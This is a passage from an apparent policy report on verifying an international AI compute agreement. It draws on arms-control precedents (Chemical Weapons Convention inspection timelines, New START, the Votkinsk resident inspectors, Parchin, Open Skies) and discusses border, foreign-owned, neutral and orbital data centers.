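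These precedents come from two traditions, and Panda (2026) complains in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people working on AI often confuse them. In the first, the IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear program stays civilian, and in the second, arms-control inspectors check that a rival is complying with an agreement. A compute agreement between rivals would belong to the second tradition, but most of the sites would be commercial, as in the first.

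The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed timetable for a suspicious site. Its rules, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, work as follows:

1. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the point of entry, usually an airport.
2. It has 24 hours from the team's arrival to accept the perimeter that the accuser has drawn around the site, or to propose a different one.
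3. It must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of arrival.
4. If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter, they can negotiate there for up to 72 hours.
5. It must give the team access within 108 hours of arrival.

If the notice is as short as the rules allow and the host takes as long as they permit, inspectors enter the site five days after the notice. For most declared facilities the limits are tighter, with up to 24 hours for the journey and three hours for a briefing. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so exercises are the only evidence of how well the deadlines would hold.

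The Additional Protocol is faster. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site for another purpose. But the notice must be in writing and give reasons, the state normally gets a chance to explain a discrepancy first, and inspectors have access only during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The protocol also provides weaker access to locations the state has never declared, which raise the most suspicion. The IAEA can ask to take environmental samples there, and a state that cannot provide access may offer a neighboring location or "other means" instead.

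The figures below show how much computation the reference cluster could do during these delays, assuming it runs at 40 percent of its 8-bit peak from the moment of notice.

| Rule | Time from notice to entry | Computation in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, inspectors already on site | 2 hours | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Additional Protocol, other visits | 24 hours | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, most declared sites | Up to 39 hours | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
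| Chemical Weapons Convention, undeclared sites | Up to 120 hours | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Only the two-hour rule would get inspectors inside before the cluster passed the strictest proposed ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the chemical weapons timetable for undeclared sites, the cluster could start and finish a training run more than three times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold while the inspectors were on their way. A five-day delay hardly matters for the loosest bans, which have a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP.

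New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 short-notice visits a year, compared with 28 under START I. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that this was less of a cut than it appears, because one visit could collect information that had previously taken two. At 18 visits a year, inspectors would reach each of the 96 data centers that Epoch AI tracks about once every five years.

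Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as The Republic recounts. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States sought its defeat in Ukraine. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The offer did not include inspections. Days after the treaty expired, Russia said it would observe the limits as long as the United States did (Associated Press, cited in Wolf 2026).

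The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory soon. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, also from the Federation, proposes that states verify nuclear limits with satellites and other remote sensors, and cooperate to make this easier. That may work for missile silos and bombers, but it would work less well for a compute agreement because satellites cannot identify chips.

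### What distance adds

The chemical weapons deadlines are counted from the team's arrival in the country, wherever the site is. A site 1,000 kilometers from the airport is about 17 hours away by road at 60 kilometers an hour, or a few hours by air plus a drive. Either trip fits within the 36 hours allowed. Many large clusters are also in places that are less remote than they look on a map. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, for example, is about two hours from Beijing by high-speed train.

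Distance matters more when the inspected state wants to stall. The state provides the transport, and a long journey gives it more plausible excuses for delay, such as a dust storm or a closed airfield. Inspectors also depend on the state to take them to the right place, so the convention lets them carry location-finding equipment and check their position against landmarks, although deserts have few.

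How much a delay hampers verification depends on what could change at the site before inspectors arrive. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so the reference cluster's 12,500 servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or some 80 truckloads of 20 tonnes. If a crew needs half an hour to disconnect, remove and load a server, 20 crews working around the clock would need 13 days to empty the building. A hundred crews would need 2.6 days and would have moved 38 percent of the servers after the first day.

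The hardware could not all be removed in a day, but much of it could be gone within the five days that the convention allows. To detect removals, the convention requires the inspected state to start recording departing vehicles no later than 12 hours after the inspection team lands. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. With minimum notice, that leaves up to a day with no record and another day with only the state's own record. Newer hardware would take less time to remove because it is lighter. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, and roughly 560 of them would match the reference cluster at less than half the weight.

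A remote site helps the verifier because trucks removing servers would be easier to spot. Placement A probably has only one road, and any satellite passing over would easily pick out dozens of heavy trucks on it in a single day. In the industrial belt of placement C, the same trucks would blend in with ordinary factory traffic. At any site, inspectors who arrive after the servers are gone would still find empty racks, oversized cooling and delivery records for the missing servers.

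Computing work is different, because an operator can stop a training run and start something else in minutes.

| Evidence | How quickly it could change | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| The job running on the chips | Minutes | Sealed recorders already in place |
| Job logs | Minutes | Copies that the verifier already holds |
| Servers | Days to weeks | Exit monitoring, lists of serial numbers |
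| Cooling plant and power supply | Months | Archived satellite images |

An operator can stop or hide a training run within minutes, faster than inspectors can fly in, so a site next to an airport poses almost the same problem as one in the desert. An agreement that depended on surprise visits to catch forbidden training would fail at both. The verifier needs recorders that are running before anyone suspects the site, and these are possible only at declared sites. At an undeclared site, the most inspectors can hope for is to find the hardware.

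### Thirty Americans at Votkinsk

Inspectors who live at the site don't have to travel there for each inspection. The best precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Its inspectors visited missile bases, production facilities and destruction sites, and the United States set up an On-Site Inspection Agency to employ them, according to Defense One (2020).

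Occasional visits were not enough to verify the INF Treaty at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and it went on assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked very much alike, and satellite images could not show which missile was inside a closed canister on a railway wagon. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors live beside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

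The American inspectors measured what left the plant and did not work in its assembly halls. The Soviet Union maintained a perimeter around the plant, and any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through one portal, with at most one road and one railway line. Inspectors could look inside a small number of missile canisters each year, and later they could also image a missile inside its canister with an X-ray scanner called CargoScan.

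The scanner caused the worst dispute. Soviet officials worried about what else its images would show, and the two sides had not agreed on how to operate the scanner. In March 1990 the plant shipped unscanned missiles over the inspectors' objections. The United States protested, and negotiators settled the procedures. Monitoring under the INF Treaty ran from July 1988 to the end of May 2001. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I until that treaty expired in December 2009, and New START did not renew the arrangement.

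Thirty inspectors is a modest staff for a campus that might hold a million H100-equivalents. Monitoring at Votkinsk's level would take 150 inspectors if a state kept all its large clusters on five campuses, but 3,000 if it spread the same hardware over a hundred sites. A verifier should therefore prefer a few very large sites. Developers already build this way when they look for empty land and spare power. An isolated campus also makes it easier to draw a perimeter and send all the freight through one gate.

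Inspections at Votkinsk worked more because the site was concentrated than because it was remote. Soviet inspectors did much the same job at Magna, on the edge of Salt Lake City. A fenced campus in placement C could also have a portal, provided it did not share its roads and loading yards with the factory next door.

A more serious limit of the comparison is that the forbidden object at Votkinsk had to pass through the gate, while a violation at a data center can consist entirely of computing, with nothing leaving the building except perhaps a file. Inspectors at the gate could keep a reliable inventory of the chips, which a limit on hardware requires. To enforce a limit on training, they would also need to enter the halls and read sealed recorders. Resident inspectors would at least make the two-hour rule usable every day, and are probably the only way to do so at a remote site.

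### The neighbors

Sensitive sites near a cluster can keep inspectors out even if the cluster itself contains nothing secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that an inspector who walks past a rack of AI chips learns little that could hurt the owner, but could learn something damaging by walking past an advanced weapon or a cutting-edge machine tool. The paper advises states to start now to keep AI infrastructure away from such things where possible. Otherwise, the need to protect nearby secrets may block a workable verification plan, or the state may have to move its servers in a hurry.

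Access for inspectors is the main difficulty with placement D, and it comes from the army base rather than the border. If the land belonged to another country, that country would also have to consent. Placement B can have a milder version of the problem, because the operator of a nuclear power station that supplies a cluster will not want foreigners to study the station's security arrangements. In placement C, the neighbor might be a chip factory with trade secrets. A cluster alone in the desert avoids this problem because there are no neighboring facilities to protect.

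Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that it exposes the monitored side to attack. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions.

In their model, one state can secretly invest in arms and the other tries to find out. In each round the investment succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes known at once. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ. So:

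chance that cheating comes to light = λ + τ(1 − λ)

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 10 percent. If the state stays closed and its rival has only spies and satellites, τ might be 20 percent, and the chance of exposure is 28 percent per round. If the state admits inspectors and τ rises to 80 percent, the chance is 82 percent. Cheating then looks unwise, because the state would probably lose whatever the agreement had given it. But inspectors may also learn where the state's defenses are weak, which improves the rival's prospects in a war. If that effect is large enough, the rival does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, and the state does better by refusing to admit inspectors at all.

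Monitoring is more important for a trained model than for a weapon because the model's owner can keep it secret. Success may therefore never become known, which would remove the first term of the formula. With the same numbers, the chance of exposure then falls to 18 percent without inspectors and 72 percent with them.

Neighboring sites are part of the second effect. An army base beside the cluster greatly increases what the inspected state might lose from a visit, without helping the verifier learn more about the chips. The same visit would be a small concession in placement A and a large one in placement D.

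Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three episodes, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The one closest to placement D is Iraq after the Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments wrongly concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the war of 2003. The Cold War record is more encouraging. Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that they could count without inspectors, but they agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought these would reveal little beyond the weapons in question.

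The Iraqi case suggests that a refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of a violation at an isolated site than at one beside a military base. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a site breaks the rules, and that a state breaking them would refuse entry 90 percent of the time. At a lone desert site, an honest state might refuse only 5 percent of the time, so a refusal should raise the verifier's suspicion from 10 percent to 67 percent. Beside an army base, an honest state might refuse 60 percent of the time, so a refusal should raise it only to 14 percent. These percentages are guesses, but similar ones would give the same pattern. Placement D would give a state a ready excuse for keeping inspectors out, and the verifier would struggle to tell whether the state had wanted one.

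### Three and a half years outside Parchin

Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran, shows how long such an argument can last. IAEA inspectors visited some of its buildings twice in 2005, took samples and found nothing of concern. The agency later received information that a different building had held a large steel chamber for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. In early 2012 it asked to see that building. Iran refused, saying that Parchin was a conventional military site the agency had already visited, and that the two sides should first agree on general terms for their work.

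While they argued, satellite images showed Iran demolishing structures near the suspect building, removing soil and laying asphalt. The agency did not get in until September 2015, when its director general visited briefly. By then the chamber was gone, and Iranian staff had collected the samples themselves while the agency monitored the process. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to support a conclusion. The agency reported that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

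Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol during the dispute over Parchin, so the IAEA had weaker rights than a compute agreement could provide. The case should still worry anyone verifying AI training. Explosives tests can leave traces in the soil, and the agency still had something to sample after three and a half years, but training leaves no residue in a building. If a dispute over a data center on a military base lasted that long, the operator could replace every server before inspectors arrived, and they would find nothing to contradict its account.

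The delay did give the verifier evidence of bad faith. Satellites recorded demolition at the site the agency had asked about, which persuaded many governments that Iran had something to hide. But the demolition did not show what had gone on in the building.

### How far managed access helps

Managed access is the standard way to handle the problem of neighbors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, turn off displays, and, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into a room. It can also ask the team to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is not part of a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. The Additional Protocol permits similar measures, as long as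 inspectors can still credibly establish that no undeclared activity is taking place.

Limiting inspectors' access to the data center alone should work well for a declared cluster beside a military base. The host could give the data center its own road and gate, screen the view toward the base, and escort inspectors from the gate to the data center, without hiding any chips from them. These measures would be cheap if the developer planned for them, but awkward to add later to a data hall in the middle of the base.

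Managed access can also help with an undeclared building. If the verifier suspects that a large shed on the base is a data center and the army says it is a tank workshop, a look from the doorway may be enough, because inspectors can easily tell tanks from server racks. If the army instead said the shed was a data center for planning logistics, a look would not be enough. The inspectors would have to establish what the chips were and what they were being used for, and the army would have good reasons to keep both secret.

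The chemical weapons rules would hinder inspectors at a data center because they expressly allow the host to cover computers and log them off. That is sensible when inspectors are looking for nerve agents, but in a data center they have come to inspect the computers. A compute agreement would have to guarantee access to the hardware while letting the host protect the models and data on it. Inspectors could read serial numbers and check seals with every screen off, which would be enough to verify a limit on chips, but they could not learn from this whether the chips had trained a forbidden model.

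The rules on exits would also need changing. The chemical convention exempts from inspection people and private cars leaving the site, which makes more sense for bulk chemicals than for small, valuable electronic parts.

The choice of inspectors may matter as much as what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team, although the accuser can ask to send an observer. Under New START, by contrast, each side inspected the other. An army would probably rather admit officials from an international body than officers from its main rival, but the rival might not trust the officials' report. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin with third-party inspectors and move toward direct inspection as confidence grows.

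Covers and screens also work only if the host knows what would give a secret away. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that better AI analysis will let a verifier detect more violations, but also infer more about everything else it observes. A photograph of a cooling pipe, a log of truck movements and a power reading may each be harmless, but together they may reveal how busy the base is. Armies that understand this will want to cover more, and inspectors will then be less sure of what they have seen.

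### Three inspections or seven

Even with perfect access, the parties would have to decide how many visits to allow. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the unclear events on site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections to verify.

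Daley observes that the Soviet offer of three visits and the American demand for seven each reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, and that neither number came from a technical expert. The American demand had come down from 20 in 1961, partly because seismology had improved, but no seismologist could have said whether the remaining doubt justified three visits or seven. Khrushchev saw every additional visit as an opportunity for spies, and President Kennedy needed a number that the Senate would accept.

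For a compute agreement, the value of three visits or seven depends heavily on where the suspicious buildings are. The satellite-screening example left the verifier with one undeclared cluster in each region, plus 5 false leads in the desert province and 2,000 in the industrial belt, or 20 after a second, independent test. If the verifier visits buildings from its list at random, its chances of reaching the cluster within a year are:

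| Region | Buildings on the list | Three visits | Seven visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert province | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Industrial belt, after two independent tests | 21 | 14% | 33% |
| Industrial belt, after one test | 2,001 | 0.15% | 0.35% |

In the desert, raising the inspection quota from Khrushchev's number to Kennedy's would raise the chance of catching a violation from about even to certain. The same increase would make little difference in the industrial belt if the second test adds little. Negotiators who expected large clusters to be built in empty regions could therefore accept a small quota.

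In placement D, the verifier might have only one building on its list and still have trouble using its quota. Each visit to a military zone burdens the inspected state more, so the state would push for a lower quota or a separate, smaller allowance for military sites. A verifier that accepted this would give up visits in the placement where satellites and electricity records are also least effective.

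## Clusters near borders and on foreign territory

A nearby border doesn't affect what satellites can observe, but aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, and the border can complicate getting it. People across the border can watch cranes, truck traffic and new power lines, and the inspected state has little control over what they report. In placement D, they could partly replace the local witnesses that a remote site lacks.

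How much a cluster's closeness to a border helps verification depends on whether the neighboring state has joined the agreement. If it has, it can fly aircraft with any camera along its own side of the border. An aircraft at an altitude of 10 km would view a cluster 10 km beyond the border at a 45-degree angle, which is good enough to photograph the walls as well as the roof. The neighbor's telecom companies would know about new fiber-optic cables across the border, but not what data they carry. A neighbor outside the agreement may not share any of this information, and the one treaty that allowed such flights also required aircraft to stay away from borders with non-members.

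### Ten kilometers from the border

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's entire territory. According to Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, no state could declare a military base off limits, and it could restrict a flight only for weather or safety reasons. By 2020 the members had made more than 1,500 flights. As written, these rules would suit placement D well, because a state could not use the army base as a reason to refuse a flight.

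Article VI of the Open Skies Treaty required observation aircraft to stay at least 10 km from the border with any state outside the treaty. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognized two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent countries, and from 2010 it barred flights within 10 km of its border with them. The United States and other members still regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which belonged to the treaty, so they held that the rule did not apply. Georgia banned Russian flights over its territory in 2012. In 2018 the dispute prevented the members from agreeing on flight quotas, and no regular flights took place that year.

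Kaliningrad, a heavily militarized piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania, borders only treaty members, so the 10 km rule did not apply there. In 2014 Russia limited each flight over it to 500 km, after a Polish flight that it said had endangered civil aircraft. The treaty's radar could map a strip at most 25 km wide, so a 500 km flight could map at most 12,500 of the region's roughly 15,000 square kilometers by radar. The cameras could cover a wider strip. In February 2020 Russia allowed a flight of 505 km. According to the Arms Control Association, an American official called this "a very slightly longer flight" that did not change the basic problem.

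On May 21, 2020, the United States announced that it would leave the Treaty on Open Skies, and it left on November 22. Its statement, reproduced in *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies*, cited the Georgian corridor, the Kaliningrad limit, and Russia's choice of a refueling airfield in occupied Crimea. It is less clear how far these disputes caused the withdrawal. American compliance reports had raised concerns since 2005 but did not formally find a violation until 2018, and the Trump administration had already left two other arms control agreements. Davis recounts that ten NATO members and two partner countries shared the concerns about Russia but said they would keep applying the treaty. Russia left in December 2021.

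A similar rule in a compute agreement would affect little territory. China's land border is about 22,000 km long, so even if none of its neighbors joined, the 10 km strip would cover about 220,000 square kilometers, or 2 percent of the country. Aircraft could also photograph the strip from outside it, since cameras used under the treaty could cover ground up to 50 km on either side of the flight path.

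The view would be less detailed, however. Suppose an aircraft at 5 km has a camera that resolves 30 cm straight down, the sharpest resolution the treaty allowed. With the same lens, the camera would resolve only about 70 cm across and 1.5 meters in depth on a cluster 10 km to the side. That is too coarse to make out most cooling equipment, and a commercial satellite can resolve finer detail.

Aircraft are more useful for thermal imaging. The treaty allowed infrared scanners with a resolution of 50 cm, seven times finer than the thermal satellite image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine. If a scanner could image a site 10 km to the side, its resolution there would be about 1.1 by 2.5 meters, still finer than the satellite image. Flights over placement D would therefore be most useful for showing which halls are running. They would not catch a short training run, because the treaty required at least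 72 hours' notice before the team arrived and another 24 hours before takeoff.

Negotiators could avoid a repeat of the Georgian dispute by listing the borders to which a flight restriction applies.

### Electricity and gas from the other side

A cluster near a border may buy its power from the neighboring country. At typical usage, the reference cluster would need 0.9 to 1.2 million megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $45 million to $60 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Trade statistics list electricity separately, and it usually crosses a border through a few metered high-voltage lines. The buyer and the seller both keep records, since one has to pay the other. A verifier that doubts the inspected state's figures can ask the exporter for its own, without the inspected state's consent. The same is true of gas, which crosses borders in metered pipelines.

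An energy exporter's meter readings are most useful when a dedicated line or pipeline runs to the cluster, because they then measure the site's supply directly. If the power enters a regional grid, the exporter knows how much crossed the border but not who used it.

The two countries' figures will also differ for innocent reasons, because some power is lost in transmission and some may pass through to a third country. If the exporter recorded 6 million megawatt-hours, losses of 3 percent would account for 180,000, so a difference of 200,000 would mean very little. If the importer recorded only 5 million, however, the difference would be about as large as the cluster's whole consumption. Losses would explain less than a fifth of it, and the verifier would have good reason to ask about the rest.

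Powering a cluster from a plant across a border has the drawback of dividing responsibility for reporting. The inspected state can declare the cluster but cannot order a meter for the foreign power plant. The plant's government might report the plant's output, or report nothing if it is outside the agreement. The plant's utility may also want to protect a good customer. Colossus 2 is a domestic example. Its gas turbines stand across a US state border, so anyone studying the site has to consult the regulators of both states. Between countries, the verifier might need two treaties or two permissions to get the same information.

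Brazil and Paraguay jointly own the 14,000 MW Itaipu dam on their border. A reference cluster powered by the dam would use little more than 1 percent of that capacity, too little to show up in the dam's output. But both governments have access to the operating records, so the verifier would not have to rely on one of them alone.

### Who answers for a foreign-owned cluster

A cluster can involve two states even if it is far from any border, because companies build and run data centers abroad. The agreement then has to specify which state declares the site, which one admits inspectors, and whose limit the chips count against.

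Earlier arms control treaties have covered weapons and facilities on foreign territory. Some of the American missiles banned by the INF Treaty were based in Western Europe. They still counted as American, and the host countries agreed to admit Soviet inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a member with facilities on another state's territory to do everything necessary to get inspectors admitted, even if the host has not joined. These rules were written mainly for government facilities, but most large AI clusters belong to companies, and a cluster's owner, operator and customers may be in different countries.

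Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, is an example. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. At the reference cluster's ratio, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 770,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement could assign this capacity in at least three ways.

| Chips count against | State responsible for Stargate UAE | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
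| The host state | United Arab Emirates | Leaves out clusters in states that have not joined |
| The operator's home state | United States | Requires knowing who the operator is |
| The user's home state | Depends on who rents the chips | The user can change without any visible sign |

If the parties apply different rules, the same chips may count twice or not at all.

International law supports both of the first two options. A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined how often the two claims give authority to different governments. They used an AI search tool to look for public reports of data centers, supercomputers and cloud projects in 193 countries, then checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775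 projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, with about $360 billion in existing and planned investment.

American companies operated 18 percent of these projects by number and 48 percent by investment value. Among projects reported to involve AI, their share by value was 56 percent. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of all the projects by number and 5 percent by value, including projects inside China.

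These are rough estimates. Investment stands in for computing power because few projects publish their chip counts, but the same money buys more in some countries than in others. The data include plans that may never be carried out, and information about China is especially limited. The largest gap is that Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which represent 36 percent of the investment. The American share of this sample could be anywhere from 48 percent, if American companies run none of those projects, to 84 percent, if they run them all. The data also predate the announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus.

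Even the lower figure is high enough to matter for an agreement. If an agreement counted chips only against the host state, about half of this investment would be assigned to governments whose companies do not run the sites. But Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim alone does not give a government control. Control also depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the government can enforce its orders.

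In Southeast Asia, companies from rival states may rent space in the same building. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on data centers in the region while American companies look for space in the same markets. Shared buildings hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. Shah and Feldman are worried about espionage, but sharing a building also makes verification harder. A satellite estimate or a meter on the grid connection covers the whole building, so the verifier would need the landlord's records to divide the total between an American tenant and a Chinese one. Inspectors visiting one tenant could also see the other's servers.

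Shah and Feldman point out that American regulators lack jurisdiction over data centers abroad, but they can still regulate the American companies that operate them. The US government can order such a company to hand over its records, though it cannot order a Malaysian landlord to let inspectors in. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who was using their servers to train AI models. That rule would have produced the records a verifier needs, but it is now effectively dead.

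The most workable arrangement is probably for the host state and the operator's home state to both declare the site, with its chips counted only once. The host would admit inspectors, and the home state would supply the company's records. If the two declarations disagreed, the verifier would know what to investigate. This works only if both states have joined the agreement, and it is less reliable if they are close allies who would gain from the same violation.

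### Data centers on neutral ground

Rival states could deliberately put some of their computing in a third country instead of sorting out who is responsible for a foreign cluster. Harack and colleagues propose neutral data centers that a third state or an international institution would control and both rivals would monitor. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both rivals' consent.

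The main purpose of a neutral site would be verification. The inspected state would bring encrypted records of its training runs there, and software that both sides had checked would test them against the rules. The verifier would learn the result without seeing the model or the data. The site could be small.

A more ambitious version would move the training itself to neutral ground. Harack and colleagues see four advantages in this:

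- The checks could run on machines in the same building, so models and data would never have to leave it, which gives hackers fewer openings.
- The verifier would trust such a site somewhat more than one run by the inspected state.
- A few large neutral sites would mean fewer data centers to monitor, and so lower costs.
- A state that left the agreement would risk losing the hardware it had placed there, which makes its promise to stay more credible.

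The third advantage is the easiest to accept, because it follows from concentration, as it did at the Votkinsk missile plant. The fourth could be large, since the chips in a reference cluster of H100s would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move their hardware to neutral territory gradually and at the same pace, so that neither takes the whole risk at once.

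The exposure that makes the promise credible also lets the host take the hardware by force, which is the main danger. Harack and colleagues compare the site to an embassy, which its own state guards but the host can always storm. The host could also restrict who and what goes in, and monitor the signals coming out. To protect its secrets, each rival might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory, without asking the other. Wiping the devices would protect the secrets but leave the host with working chips. Destroying them would deny the host both, but a false alarm could then lead one party to ruin the other's investment.

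Harack and colleagues do not think a neutral data center would give its host much power, especially if several countries had one. That is plausible for small sites that only run checks, but much less so for a site with a large share of a major power's training hardware, which could be worth seizing for its own sake.

Security is the main technical obstacle. Harack and colleagues say that some of these security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that joint monitoring makes them harder because it brings people and equipment from two rival states into the same building. They think construction could start immediately, perhaps with a small site cut off from outside networks. But they also say the idea may prove infeasible, in which case several of their other verification schemes would fail too.

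### Data centers under attack

Other states, as well as the host government, can threaten a cluster on foreign soil. In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon's cloud division said that two of its sites in the Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to put out fires caused further damage. In April, Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after another Iranian attack but did not name the company (MEA Tech Watch, *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time*, 2026).

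The March strikes disrupted financial, business and consumer services, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The strikes are evidence that any large data center in the region is at physical risk, whatever it computes. Iran also named Stargate UAE as a target, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

An attack on a cluster might destroy the seals and meters that verifiers rely on, and inspectors could not safely visit. Afterwards, they would have to account for every chip the operator reported lost, which would be much easier if the verifier already held a list of serial numbers outside the country.

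The threat of attack may also make states reluctant to declare their clusters, because an enemy could use the declared coordinates to choose targets. This objection is weaker for large sites. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at Notre Dame whom Chan interviewed, notes that data centers are massive and hard to hide, so an enemy with satellites would probably find the large ones anyway.

The strikes also weaken the case for a few big neutral sites. Hosting hardware from both rivals might discourage either from attacking, but it would not deter a third state with its own dispute. Spreading the hardware among several hosts would reduce the loss from any one attack but would leave more sites to monitor.

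### Data centers in orbit

A data center in orbit has no host state. In November 2026, American regulators approved SpaceX's plan for a million "orbital compute modules" (Combs, 2026, *US gives SpaceX approval for data centres in space*). *China's lead in orbital data centres risks leaving Europe behind* (Euronews, 2026) reports that China has made computing in space a national priority. The Lowy Institute notes that the technology is still unproven at this scale and that SpaceX has reportedly cautioned investors about it.

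The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming an orbit, but every satellite should have a responsible state. The state that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it, as the International Bar Association's *In orbit* explains. A compute agreement could use the same rule to decide which state declares an orbital cluster and whose limit it counts against. That would be simpler than settling the same questions for Stargate UAE. A proposal in Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* would make explicit that the registering state's authority covers the computing on board as well as the hardware, much as a ship falls under the laws of the country whose flag it flies.

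Clear jurisdiction over a satellite does not help the countries whose data it processes. In *The sovereignty question of orbital data centres*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Khotcholava (2026) warns that orbital data centers could weaken developing states' sovereignty over their data unless governments close gaps in the rules. Few states are likely to register large orbital clusters. A single company already owns most of the more than 14,000 active satellites and launches them from one country, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026). An agreement might therefore need only a few members to cover nearly all computing in orbit, but other states would depend on what those members declared.

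Launches are hard to miss because early-warning satellites detect the rocket's heat and ground radars then track what it leaves in orbit. If each module used 100 kW for computing, to take an illustrative figure, the reference cluster would need 1,300 modules. At the reference cluster's power use per H100-equivalent, each module would hold about 77 H100-equivalents, which exceeds the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

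Estimating a satellite's capacity could even be easier than estimating a building's. Its solar panels set a ceiling on its power. In near-constant sunlight, the whole reference cluster would need about a third of a square kilometer of panels, roughly a fortieth of the area it would need on the ground. And because there is no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite has to radiate nearly all of it:

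heat radiated = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × radiator area × temperature⁴

Here the heat is in watts, the area in square meters and the temperature in kelvin. Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 60°C, the cluster would need roughly 100,000 square meters of radiators, with both faces radiating. If the verifier knew their area and emissivity, an error of 10 kelvin in the temperature would change the power estimate by only about 12 percent. However, most states lack the sensors to measure a distant satellite this accurately, and the verifier would also have to correct for heat from the sun and the Earth. The same method does not work for a building on the ground.

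None of these measurements would identify the chips or reveal what they were computing, and inspectors cannot visit. The Outer Space Treaty opens installations on the Moon to visits from other members but has no such rule for satellites in orbit. Inspectors would have to count the chips at the factory or launch site and seal the module until launch. That count would stay valid longer than one in a building, because servers in orbit are hard to replace. The operator can still change the software by radio, so the count could support only a limit on hardware.

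## Compute split among several sites, and evidence that does not depend on location

Placements A to D each put the whole reference cluster in one place. A developer could instead spread the chips over several sites and link them. Each site would then need less land, cooling and power, which would weaken the signatures visible in satellite images and electricity records. How far a developer can split the cluster depends on how much data the sites have to exchange.

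### Why training has favored one site

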